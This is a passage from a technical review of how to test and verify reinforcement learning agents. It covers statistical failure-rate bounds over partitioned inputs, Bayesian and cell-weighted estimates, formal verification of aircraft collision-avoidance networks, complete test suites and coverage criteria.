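| 50 | 149 | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 99 | 198 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Coverage is 100% in every row. The last row is exactly proportional, so the two bounds agree.

The lander that starts one in five descents in the same cell is a milder case of the same problem. One pass per cell gives a 95% upper bound of 19% on its failure rate, which is consistent with the true rate of 10%. In general, one pass per cell gives a bound of at least 0.95 times the busiest cell's share of use. A cell with no tests adds its entire share to the bound.

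The bound also depends on whether the tester considers all the cells together. With 100 equally busy cells and one passed test in each, a separate 95% confidence bound on each cell's failure probability would be 95%, and the weighted average of those bounds would also be 95%. The joint calculation gives 3.0%, because many cells with high failure probabilities would be very unlikely to all pass. None of these bounds holds if the tester always runs the midpoint of each cell. An agent could pass at every midpoint and fail almost everywhere else, and repeating the same tests would never reveal those failures.

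### After a failure and a repair

Developers usually find some failures, change the agent and test again. Littlewood and Wright warn against repeating the original test after each repair, since even a bad system will eventually pass given enough attempts. Their rule still counts the old failure. With one failure on record, the protection software needs 6,635 tests in total, so the repaired version must pass 5,635 more if the failure came on test 1,000, or 2,033 more if it came on test 4,602. They do not allow for repairs that introduce new failures, which is a serious gap for RL because retraining can change the agent's behaviour in every cell.

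The choice of tests also affects how good the repaired system is. Frankl and colleagues call this *delivered reliability*, and measure it by the failure rate that remains after developers have repaired everything the tests exposed. Suppose failure region $j$ has probability $q_j$ in operational use and each test hits it with probability $d_j$. If finding a region always leads to a perfect repair, the expected failure rate after $T$ tests is

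$$\sum_j q_j(1-d_j)^T.$$

In operational testing, $d_j=q_j$. A tester who looks for failures hopes to raise $d_j$, but raising it only for regions with a tiny $q_j$ helps little.

They illustrate this with a program that has six cells and one failure region in each. One region causes a failure in 1% of uses and each of the other five in 0.1%, so the program's initial failure rate is 1.5%. The tester has six tests and wants to reduce this rate to 1%. With one test per cell, the chance of hitting the large region is 1%, much lower than the chance of hitting each small region.

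| Method | Chance of finding any failure | Expected failure rate after repair | Chance of reaching 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six operational tests | 8.7% | 1.44% | 5.8% |
| One per cell, small regions always found | 100% | 0.99% | 100% |
| One per cell, small regions found 70% of the time | 99.8% | 1.14% | 17.6% |
| One per cell, small regions found 50% of the time | 96.9% | 1.24% | 4.1% |

(The published table gives 0.10% as the expected rate in the second row, but the stated assumptions lead to 0.99%.)

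In the last row, the tester who covers every cell is eleven times as likely to find a failure as the operational tester, but slightly less likely to reach the target. Covering every cell still leaves a lower expected failure rate, so the better method depends on what the developers need. Frankl and colleagues chose the numbers as an illustration and don't suggest that they are typical. But the example shows why a long list of repaired failures is poor evidence that few important ones remain.

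### Very low failure rates

Some systems must fail so rarely that no practical number of tests could confirm that they meet the requirement. Frankl and colleagues cite Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) for this conclusion. A common example is the computers that control civil aircraft, whose required failure probability is about $10^{-9}$ per hour. Showing this with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 525,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce that to about 525 years. Better statistics can't do much about this, because the problem is a lack of evidence.

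Simulation makes it possible to run many more tests. If an episode takes one second to simulate, a thousand processors can run 4.6 billion episodes in 53 days. However, the resulting bound applies only to the failure rate in the simulator. If one real episode in 10,000 involves something that the simulator leaves out, such as ice on a sensor, the agent might fail in all of those episodes, so no number of simulated passes would support a claim that it fails in only one real episode in a million.

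### Using what is known before testing

Developers normally know something about a system before they test it, and a prior lets them use that knowledge. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) derives formulas that combine random test results with the distribution of inputs and prior assumptions about the failure rate.

The estimated failure rate can depend heavily on the prior, especially when the tests are divided into cells. With a uniform prior on the overall failure rate, the average estimate after $n$ passes is $1/(n+2)$, or about 1% for 100 passes. But if the same 100 passes are spread over 100 equally busy cells, one per cell, and the tester gives each cell its own independent uniform prior, the estimate is 1/3 in every cell and therefore 33% overall. The estimates differ because 100 independent uniform priors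 together imply near certainty, before any testing, that the overall failure rate is between 40% and 60%, an implausible belief that a tester could easily adopt by accident.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs they can justify, such as a probability $\phi$ that the failure rate is no higher than the engineers' target $\varepsilon$, instead of a full prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to autonomous vehicles, with miles driven in place of tests. They find the prior that fits the assessor's beliefs and gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is at most $b$, where $b > \varepsilon$.

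When no test has failed, the worst prior puts probability $\phi$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$, where a system breaks the claim but is hardest to expose. The confidence after $n$ passes is then at least

$$\frac{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\phi)(1-b)^n}.$$

Suppose the claim is at most one failure in a million, and the engineers' target was one in a hundred million. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that they met the target needs about 2.4 million passed tests to be 99% confident in the claim. One who starts out 50% sure needs 4.6 million, about the same as without a prior, and one who starts out 10% sure needs 6.9 million. An assessor who starts out 99% sure needs no tests, so the argument for the starting belief should be checked as carefully as the tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on the record of similar systems, simulations,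 and formal checks of simple safety subsystems that can stop the vehicle.

A failure changes which prior is the worst case. Zhao and colleagues also have the assessor state the lowest physically possible failure rate, for example $10^{-15}$ per mile because a tyre may burst. After a failure, the worst prior can put the favourable belief at this rate, and a system that good would almost never have failed. With these numbers, a single failure raises the requirement for the assessor who began at 90% from 2.4 million tests to about 23 million. An assessor without a prior would need 6.6 million after one failure.

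According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), high prior confidence can reduce the necessary road testing to a feasible amount. The level of detail in the records also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can wrongly intervene or wrongly fail to intervene. They find that counting errors without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the counts cautiously. An RL tester who records only "pass" or "fail" may have the same problem if some failures are much more dangerous than others.

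### Estimating the failure rate cell by cell

Another approach estimates each cell's failure rate separately and weights it by how often the cell occurs in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed such a model for neural network classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended it in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* and tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot.

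In this method, the tester first measures how far apart inputs of different classes are in the existing data, and makes the cells small enough that each should contain only one true class. Next, the tester estimates each cell's share of use, $p_i$, by *kernel density estimation*, which places a smooth bump at every recorded input and adds the bumps. The tester then draws random inputs from each cell and counts how many the network gets wrong to estimate $\theta_i$. Finally, the tester estimates the overall failure rate as the weighted sum $\sum_i\hat p_i\hat\theta_i$, where the hats mark estimated values.

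Errors in either input affect the total. Assuming that all the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is

$$\sum_i\left[\hat\theta_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_i)+\hat p_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_i)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_i)\right].$$

A mistake about how often a cell occurs matters most in cells where the network often fails, and a mistake about the failure rate matters most in common cells.

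Weighting cells by how often their inputs occur can change the estimated failure rate substantially. In a two-dimensional example with 62,500 cells, the unweighted average failure rate was 0.30% and the weighted one 0.49%, because most errors lay near a class boundary in a region where inputs were common. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues tested the 170,000 most common cells, and weighting reduced the estimate from 10.7% to 3.7%.

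The two-dimensional example gives reason to doubt the precision of these estimates. The network misclassified 1.8% of the separate test data, nearly four times the weighted sum. If those data came from the operational profile, as the model assumes, both figures estimate the same quantity. One possible cause of the gap is that, in cells with no labelled data, the tester takes the network's most common answer as the correct one. A cell in which the network is consistently wrong therefore looks almost perfect.

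The published upper bound for this example is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The formula gives that bound only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the bound is about 0.88%.

Assuming that the cells' errors are independent also makes the bound tighter. When 62,500 equally important cells have independent errors of the same size, the error in their average is 250 times smaller than the error in a single cell. If all the errors went in the same direction, averaging would not reduce them. The random samples within different cells can be independent, but the estimated weights are not, because neighbouring cells rely on the same recorded inputs. Dong and colleagues accept the assumption mainly because it keeps the calculation manageable.

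The model has a more basic flaw when every test passes, because it then estimates both the failure rate and the variance in each cell as zero. A hundred cells with two passes each would produce an overall estimate and upper bound of zero, whereas the zero-failure bound for 200 random tests that all pass is 1.5% at 95% confidence. The model's formulas rely on an approximation that needs many samples per cell, preferably including some failures.

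There may also be too many cells to test. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing only the most common cells until they make up, for example, 99% of use, and assuming that the network always fails in the rest. This is sound and cautious, but it adds a full percentage point to the estimated failure rate. A claim of one failure in a million would require the untested cells to make up less than a millionth of use.

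The model fits an RL agent best when the cells divide its starting configurations. The test oracle then checks each run, so the tester doesn't have to guess the correct answer for an empty cell. The tester must still estimate how often each start occurs and how starts are distributed within a cell.

### Cells that no test has reached

A tester often doesn't know how many cells there are or how often each one occurs, which makes it hard to estimate the share of use that falls in untested cells. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a new species. Marcel Böhme has applied their methods to software testing, treating new program behaviours as new species.

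The simplest estimate needs only the number of cells that the tests have reached exactly once, $f_1$. After $n$ random tests from the operational profile, the estimated probability that the next test enters a new cell is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This follows because a cell with share $p_i$ receives exactly one of the $n$ tests with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Summing this over all cells and dividing by $n$ gives $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, the expected share of use in cells that are still unreached after $n-1$ tests. When $n$ is large, the expected share after $n$ tests is almost the same.

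For example, if 10,000 tests reach 30 cells exactly once each, about 0.3% of future episodes will begin in a new cell. The tests might have reached only a tiny fraction of all possible cells, but most of the others hardly ever occur. If the cells of the parking agent's grid were equally likely, almost every test would land in a different cell, and the estimate would correctly be close to 100%.

This estimate is often more informative than a coverage percentage, and researchers use similar methods to judge how complete a catalogue of driving scenarios is. But it concerns only new cells, and an agent can also fail in a cell where it has already passed. If every cell were homogeneous, an agent that had passed all its tests could fail only in new cells, and 0.3% would be an estimated ceiling on its failure rate. Even then, the ordinary bound from the same 10,000 passes is tighter, at 0.03% with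 95% confidence, and it requires no assumption about the cells. The estimate is therefore more useful for deciding whether to keep exploring than for bounding the failure rate. It also requires tests drawn at random from the operational profile, so it does not apply directly to coverage-guided testing, which deliberately favours new states.

Hamlet and Taylor tried a stricter approach, based on Leslie Valiant's theory of learning, in which the number of tests needed grows with the number of different kinds of successful run. To be 99% confident that unseen failures make up less than a millionth of all runs, a tester needs about 5 million tests if there is one kind of successful run, 19 million if there are ten and 120 million if there are a hundred. Hamlet and Taylor consider this theory more questionable than the ordinary bound, partly because testers can't easily draw independent samples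 from all the ways a program might run.

### Retraining and the operational profile

All these methods assume that the operational profile stays the same between testing and use. For ordinary software, the profile comes mainly from users and the environment. An RL agent also helps create its own profile, because its actions determine which states it meets next. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Dong, Zhao and Huang, 2021), a policy and an environment together induce a probability distribution over trajectories. A different policy induces a different distribution, even in the same environment.

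Suppose a lander enters a region of high speed near the ground in 1% of its descents and crashes in 5% of those, so 0.05% of all descents end in a crash there. After retraining to save fuel, the lander brakes later and enters the region in 30% of its descents. Even if it still crashes in 5% of those, the share of all descents that end in a crash there rises to 1.5%. A tester who measured each cell's new failure rate but weighted it by how often the lander entered that cell before retraining would miss the increase.

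Dong, Zhao and Huang estimate both parts from the behaviour of the policy they are assessing. They record a robot's trajectories, group its states into a few risk levels by distance to the nearest obstacle, and count how often it moves from each level to every other. From these counts they calculate the probability of a collision. This method captures changes in where the robot goes, but the risk levels leave out speed and direction, like the spacecraft grid that recorded only position. If the recorded runs contain no collision, their basic estimate of the collision probability is zero, however few the runs.

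The distribution of starting configurations is usually more stable, since the environment often sets it. It can still shift if each task begins where the last one ended, or if people give the agent harder jobs once it improves. For vehicles, Zhao, Salako and colleagues assume that thoroughly retraining a component changes the failure rate, and they use old test results only with an explicit belief about how the old and new rates are related.

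Without such a belief, the tester has to run the new policy. The tester can reuse the old starting configurations, and if the new policy passes them all, the zero-failure bound will hold for it. But this works only if the developers did not train the policy on those configurations or select it because it passed them.

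## Cases where checking every region amounts to a proof

Passed tests alone can lower the upper bound on an agent's failure rate, but they can't bring it to zero. A partition could do that if the result of one test in each cell held for the whole cell. Showing that it does requires knowledge from outside the tests, which researchers have supplied for small agents and some ordinary control software.

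### Why a perfect partition leaves nothing to test

Hamlet and Taylor show how to build a partition in which every cell is homogeneous. They group the inputs by the program's actual output, group them again by the output the specification requires, and intersect the two groupings. All inputs in a resulting cell have the same actual output and the same required output, so they either all pass or all fail. Hamlet and Taylor therefore prove that the program is correct if and only if it passes one test from each nonempty cell.

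Hamlet and Taylor describe a partition that they call "perfectly useless for testing". Their example is a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. One possible cell holds the isosceles triangles that the program reports as equilateral. To run one test per cell, the tester has to know whether this cell contains any triangles. If it does, the program is wrong. If this cell and all the other cells of misclassified triangles are empty, the program is right, and the tester has proved it without running any tests.

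For an RL agent judged pass or fail, the perfect partition has two cells, the starting states from which it succeeds and those from which it fails, and the whole difficulty is finding the boundary between them.

### How far one test reaches

Suppose that a test returns a number as well as a verdict. For a lander, this could be the highest survivable touchdown speed minus the actual one, so that a crash gives a negative number. Call this safety margin $m(x)$ for a run from start $x$, and suppose that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between starts:

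$$|m(x)-m(y)|\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

If the agent passes a test from start $x$ with margin $m$, its margin from any start at distance $r$ from $x$ is at least $m-Lr$, which is positive whenever $r<m/L$. One test therefore shows that the agent is safe from every start less than $m/L$ away from $x$. If the balls around the tested starts cover the whole set of starts, the agent is safe from all of them.

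In the lander example, if sideways speed and tilt are each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the 100 cells are 0.1 wide and the corners of each cell are 0.071 from its centre. If $L$ is 10 metres per second per unit, a test at the centre proves the whole cell safe when the lander touches down with at least 0.71 metres per second to spare. A landing with 0.3 metres per second to spare proves safety only within a disc covering 28% of the cell, so the tester has to test more starts in that cell. A pass recorded without its margin proves only that the tested start is safe. Midpoints are the best places to test here, although they were useless for the statistical bound.

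The weak point is the upper bound on $L$. The steepest change between any two tests gives only a lower bound, because the margin could drop more steeply around a failure small enough to fit between tests. An upper bound has to come from the network's weights and the equations of motion, and it tends to grow with the length of the episode. If each step can stretch the distance between two runs by 10%, a hundred steps can stretch it by a factor of about 13,800, and the radius that a test shows to be safe may shrink by the same factor.

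There may also be no finite $L$, because an agent that chooses between separate actions can turn left from one state and right from a state just beside it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe a near-collision between two aircraft that probably began with such a jump. The bearing of the other aircraft passed from −180° to 180°, which is the same direction but the opposite end of the network's input range. The advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the aircraft met.

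### Following whole cells through time

Interval analysis bounds the network's outputs over a whole cell without needing a single $L$. For example, if a neuron outputs $\max(0, 2a-b)$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.2, its output must lie between 0.6 and 0.9. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the score of every action. If the lowest possible score of one action is above the highest possible score of every other action, the agent takes that action throughout the cell. The ranges are often wider than necessary, but they always contain the true values, so the method may fail to confirm a cell where the action is constant but will never wrongly confirm one where it varies.

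Proving that an agent is safe requires knowing where its actions lead, as well as which action it takes in every cell. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft, the "intruder". Its designers modelled encounters as an MDP and computed a table of scores for every action in every state. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, and could be replaced by neural networks that take up about 3 megabytes. These networks learned by imitating the table rather than by trial and error, but they are still policies for an MDP, so the same methods apply to RL agents.

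Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two simpler public systems modelled on early versions of the ACAS X family. VerticalCAS tells an aircraft to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS tells it to turn. Their check works as follows:

1. Divide the states into cells, and use a verification tool to list every piece of advice that the network could give anywhere in each cell.
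2. Mark all the cells in which an encounter can begin.
3. For each marked cell and each possible piece of advice, use the equations of motion to compute a region that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later. Mark every cell that this region touches.
4. Repeat until a marked cell contains a near mid-air collision, or until the set of marked cells stops changing.

A near mid-air collision means the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the marked set stops changing and contains no such state, every later step will produce the same set, so the guarantee holds for all later times. A test that ends at a time limit can't show what happens after that limit.

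Both systems passed:

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Queries to the verification tool | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Time for the queries | 5.54 CPU-hours | 227 CPU-hours |
| Intruder's motion | Level flight | Straight flight at 185 feet per second |
| Separation proved | 390 feet vertically | 1,046 feet horizontally |

The networks disagreed with the original tables in 5.1% and 2.1% of states, so a proof of safety does not require a perfect copy.

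The assumptions are narrow. In HorizontalCAS, the protected aircraft always flies at 200 feet per second and turns at exactly the advised rate. The proof failed when the turn rates could vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to give warnings more often, and the proof held with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. The MDP behind the system had allowed the intruder to turn at up to 1 degree per second, so the proof covers less than the designers had planned for. An MDP can give unlikely manoeuvres little weight, but this check rejects a system if any collision is possible. VerticalCAS was more robust. With an extra 5 feet per second squared of uncertainty in the aircraft's acceleration, its proof still held and left 101 feet of separation. It failed at 6 feet per second squared.

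A failed check does not show that the system is unsafe. The collision may exist only because the computed regions are larger than the real ones.

### Working backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran studied 45 networks from an early ACAS Xu prototype, which are larger than those in HorizontalCAS, and allowed a full range of speeds for both aircraft. They changed the system so that it rounds the state to a grid before the network receives it. The network then gives the same advice everywhere in a cell, so one run per cell is enough to determine it. The aircraft can still move differently from different points in a cell.

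The search works backward from collisions. For each cell of collision states, it computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keeps only the states in which the network would have given the advice that led there. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or it reaches a state where the aircraft are still out of range of each other. In the second case, it has found a complete path to a collision.

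Covering the collision states took 1,267,200 cells, one for each combination of 4 position cells, 11 speeds for the protected aircraft, 12 speeds for the intruder, 240 headings, 5 possibilities for the previous advice, and 2 altitude cases (a constant or a changing difference). The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters without the rounding, and the aircraft also collided under the original system. In one encounter, the protected aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back in.

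These collisions are strong evidence because the assumptions favoured the system. The intruder flew in a straight line at a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft followed all advice immediately.

The same method can also prove safety over a smaller range. For protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, it checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and found no path to a collision, although there was one at 964 feet per second. The proof holds only for a system that actually rounds its inputs, and the analysis checks for collisions only once per second.

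Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same ideal assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million. When the altitude difference was changing, a batch contained 0.07 collisions on average, so about 93% of batches would contain none. From a batch with no collisions, a tester could correctly conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 500,000 of these random encounters end in a collision. The backward search still found the collisions because it did not rely on them being common.

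Searching backward from the collisions also takes much less computation. With both speeds fixed as in HorizontalCAS, the search needed 38,400 cells and took 60.6 seconds, or at most about 2 CPU-hours on the same server. Julian and Kochenderfer needed 227 CPU-hours, but their proof applies to networks that do not round their inputs.

### Larger networks and complete tables

Verification tools now handle much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and supports many kinds of network, including the Transformers used in language models. It computes bounds like those above and repeatedly splits the cases it can't yet decide.

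A typical task in the competition is to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. Such a proof is little evidence of how an agent behaves across a large set of states or over a long episode. Bak and Tran point out that most work on the ACAS Xu networks has also checked single decisions, such as whether the network orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead. Because these properties don't cover sequences of decisions, an agent can satisfy all of them and still crash.

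A proof that leaves almost no margin may also not hold for the network running on the aircraft, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic and computers round their calculations. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples whose outputs missed the required values by up to 0.0001, because different software can give different results for them.

Another approach checks the network against a table that already contains the right answers. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran networks for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance at every point in the tables the networks were trained on. For each wrong answer, they stored a correction in a small table, which the system checks before it uses the network. The best designs matched at least 97% of the original entries without the corrections and 100% with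 them. The combined system is almost a thousand times smaller than the original table in the horizontal case and more than ten times smaller in the vertical case.

This guarantee covers only the grid points. An earlier version of the method covered the space between them with 304,000 boxes, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft already at the same altitude. Christensen and colleagues add that the full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones they used. The method proves that the system agrees with the table, so if the table's advice leads to a collision, the corrected network will give the same advice.

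### Bounding the probability of failure

The collision studies checked whether a failure was possible. When chance affects the episode, a small probability of failure may be unavoidable, so the useful result is an upper bound on that probability. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute such bounds for RL agents whose chosen actions are sometimes not executed correctly.

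They start with boxes of starting states and split each box into pieces until the network chooses the same action everywhere in a piece. The equations of motion then give a new box that contains every possible next state, and the known probabilities of a misfire become the probabilities of moving to each new box. The result is a finite MDP whose states are boxes. A box that touches the failure region counts as a failure. For any other box $b$, the bound on the probability of failing within $k$ steps is

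$$\hat p_k(b)=\max_j\sum_{b'}P(b,j,b')\,\hat p_{k-1}(b'),$$

where $j$ runs over the pieces of the box, $P(b,j,b')$ is the probability of moving from piece $j$ to box $b'$, and $\hat p_0(b)=0$. The maximum is needed because the agent could be in any of the pieces. Bacci and Parker prove that the true probability of failure from every state in the box is at most $\hat p_k(b)$.

They tried this on agents that balance a pendulum and a pole on a cart, where each action had a 20% chance of running twice. The pendulum has only two state variables, yet its model grew to about 225,000 boxes. The largest models covered seven time steps and took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. For some regions of the pendulum's starting states the bound was zero, which proves that the agent can't fail from there within seven steps, but not that it stays safe afterwards.

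*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the method to agents that choose their actions at random. An action's probability can vary within a box, so the model stores a range of probabilities for each action, and the method splits boxes until these ranges are narrow enough.

The shape of the cells can decide whether the result is useful. For one of these agents, which has to keep a ball bouncing, rectangular cells gave a bound of 63% on the probability of failing within 20 steps, which is too high to be of much use. With eight-sided cells and otherwise the same settings, the bound was zero, and the calculation took 33 minutes instead of 30. For an agent that controls the distance to the car in front, the bounds ranged from 3.1% to 62%, depending on the shape and fineness of the cells and on whether the method merged overlapping ones.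 A coarse partition makes the agent look worse than it is here, which is a safer error than the false reassurance it gives with sampled tests.

### Complete test suites

For some ordinary software, one test per cell can amount to a proof. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) defines a set of tests as *complete* if, under stated assumptions about the program, every correct version passes all of them and every faulty version fails at least one.

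One example is the controller of a driverless freight train, which reads inputs such as position and speed and decides whether to accelerate, coast or brake. Its design has six internal states, and the conditions in the design, such as whether the train is above the maximum speed, divide the inputs into 28 classes. About 600 tests, none longer than four steps, are enough to prove that the code matches the design, and each class needs only one representative input. The proof holds only if the code uses the same conditions as the design and has no extra internal states, which engineers can check by analysing the source code. If they can't rule out extra states, the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states they allow for.

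*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) uses the term *fault domain* for the collection of faulty programs the tester considers possible. The classic choice is every machine with at most $m$ states. The paper shows that some well-known methods also catch every fault in much larger collections.

Huang and Peleska (2026), in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, prove that testing a finite number of inputs can be enough even when infinitely many are possible. In their example, the input is any whole number. The program may branch on whether the number is positive, whether it is even, and whether it lies strictly between −10 and 10. It may output $0$, $x$, $x^2$, $2x$ or $x+1$. The three conditions divide the inputs into eight classes, but tests built from four numbers, −11, −2, 7 and 14, can expose every possible fault.

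The four numbers work because at least one of them satisfies each pair of compatible conditions, and because the five formulas give five different results for each number. Any sequence of inputs can therefore be replaced by one that uses only these four numbers and takes the same branches in both the design and the program. If the design and the program give the same outputs on the replacement, they must use the same formulas, so their outputs also match on the original sequence. Suppose a faulty program checks at one point whether the number is positive when it should check whether it is odd. Given 7 and then 14, the correct program outputs 14 and 14, while the faulty one outputs 14 and 15.

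The proof also depends on a reliable reset between tests and on a known limit on the number of internal states. If the program contained a special rule for the input 1,000, it could pass every test and still be wrong. The tester has to exclude such rules another way, usually by reading the code.

Testers can't read a short list of conditions from a trained network. Each neuron in an ACAS Xu network is either on or off, so 300 neurons have up to $2^{300}$ combinations, about $10^{90}$. Complete test suites also need a design that specifies the correct response to every input, and developers often use RL because they can't write such a design. Even for the train, Eder and colleagues recommend complete suites only for individual software modules. Some of the module tests make the train's measured position jump in ways that would hardly ever happen on a real journey, and these tests end long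 before the train reaches its destination.

### The number of cells

In a full grid, each added variable multiplies the number of cells to check. HorizontalCAS took 227 CPU-hours for 74.1 million cells, which is about 91 cells per second. At that speed, the checks would take:

| Variables | Bins per variable | Cells | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | $10^4$ | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 100 | $10^6$ | 3 hours |
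| 5 | 100 | $10^{10}$ | 3.5 years |
| 15 | 100 | $10^{30}$ | $3.5\times10^{20}$ years |
| 47 | 2 | $1.4\times10^{14}$ | 49,000 years |

The last row is the simulated humanoid, which has 47 starting values. A large computing centre could check the number of cells listed there, but they would be far too coarse. If every variable runs from 0 to 1, the corners of such a cell are 1.71 from its centre, compared with 0.071 in the lander's grid. Clearing cells with the same margin and $L$ as in the lander example would require 49 bins per variable, or about $10^{79}$ cells.

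Researchers can often avoid a full grid. Julian and Kochenderfer used small cells near a collision and large ones elsewhere, and Bak and Tran removed variables by measuring positions relative to the intruder. Verification tools split a region only when they can't yet determine whether the property holds there, which lets them handle images with thousands of pixels. How much these methods help depends on the problem, and in the worst case the number of splits still grows exponentially.

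### When the model of the environment is wrong

All the proofs about agents in this section depend on a model of how the environment responds, and real flights can depart from such a model in ordinary ways. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for a pilot responding up to three seconds late, they could no longer rule out a collision under VerticalCAS, because the system kept reversing its advice before the pilot had acted on it. Forbidding a second reversal restored the proof. When they allowed for errors of up to 5% in the measured position for HorizontalCAS, the calculation took about a hundred times longer and the proof failed.

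If the assumptions hold in most episodes but not all, the proof still supports a weaker claim:

$$P(\text{failure})\le P(\text{assumptions broken})+P(\text{failure and assumptions hold}).$$

If a proof rules out every collision when the pilot responds promptly, but the pilot responds late in one encounter in 1,000, the proof supports a collision rate of at most one in 1,000 encounters. Checking more cells would not lower that limit, just as it would not make up for conditions missing from a simulator.

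Errors in the probabilities are sometimes less serious. If a box has a failure bound of zero because no sequence of misfires leads to a failure, the bound stays at zero even if misfires are more common than assumed. The bound can be wrong if a new kind of misfire occurs, such as an action that runs three times. For bounds above zero, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability of any event at each step can change the probability of failure within $k$ steps by up to $k\varepsilon$. If actions run twice 30% of the time instead of 20%, this limit is 70 percentage points over seven steps.

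When the equations of motion are unknown, developers can estimate a model from recorded runs. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, do this while an agent is still learning. They divide the states into boxes, estimate the probability of moving between boxes from the agent's experience, and use the model to find likely routes to unsafe states. The agent then practises on these routes offline. This reduced safety violations during learning by an average of 40.3% compared with standard methods. The model resembles the finite MDPs of Bacci and Parker, but Ji and Filieri assume every region is safe until the agent finds an unsafe state there, so the model can't be used to prove that unexplored regions are safe.

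## Experiments on coverage and fault detection in programs and neural networks

Without a proof, a tester has to judge whether the tests run so far are enough. *Coverage and its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) lists this question first among its questions about *test suites*, which are sets of tests run together. Testers usually can't answer it directly because they don't know how many faults remain. Coverage is a popular substitute because it is easy to measure. Researchers have been checking how well it works since the early 1990s for ordinary programs and since 2017 for neural networks.

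### Rules for deciding that tests are enough

An *adequacy criterion* is a rule that accepts or rejects a test set, such as "the tests must run every statement in the program". In *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (1986), Elaine Weyuker listed properties that a sensible criterion should have. Every program should have an adequate test set, and for some programs a set that omits some possible inputs should be adequate. The empty set should never be adequate. An adequate set should stay adequate when the tester adds more tests, a property called *monotonicity*. Weyuker also held that two programs that compute the same function may need different tests because their code is different, and that tests that are adequate for a whole program may be inadequate for one of its parts.

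A grid over an agent's starting configurations satisfies Weyuker's simpler axioms, but the same starts cover the grid for every agent, regardless of its network. This isn't a defect in itself, since Weyuker was writing about criteria based on a program's code, but it means that full coverage can't show whether the tests suit a particular agent.

One criterion *subsumes* another if every test set that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, taking every branch in a program normally subsumes running every statement. Phyllis Frankl and Weyuker showed in the early 1990s that the stricter criterion doesn't necessarily find more faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) add in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that experiments haven't settled whether stricter criteria find more faults either.

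Suppose a lander can start with a tilt of up to 30 degrees and crashes only from tilts between 10 and 20 degrees. One rule requires a test with a tilt above 10 degrees, and a stricter rule requires one above 20. Any test set that meets the stricter rule also meets the looser one. However, a tester who draws one tilt at random from the range a rule permits has a 50% chance of seeing a crash under the looser rule and no chance under the stricter one.

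Frankl and Weyuker also found a condition under which a stricter criterion, with one random test per cell, is always at least as likely to find a failure as a looser one. Roughly, each cell of the looser criterion must consist of whole cells of the stricter one, and no cell of the stricter one may be used twice. Splitting the cells of a grid meets this condition, so the guarantee holds for the finer grid over the coarser one.

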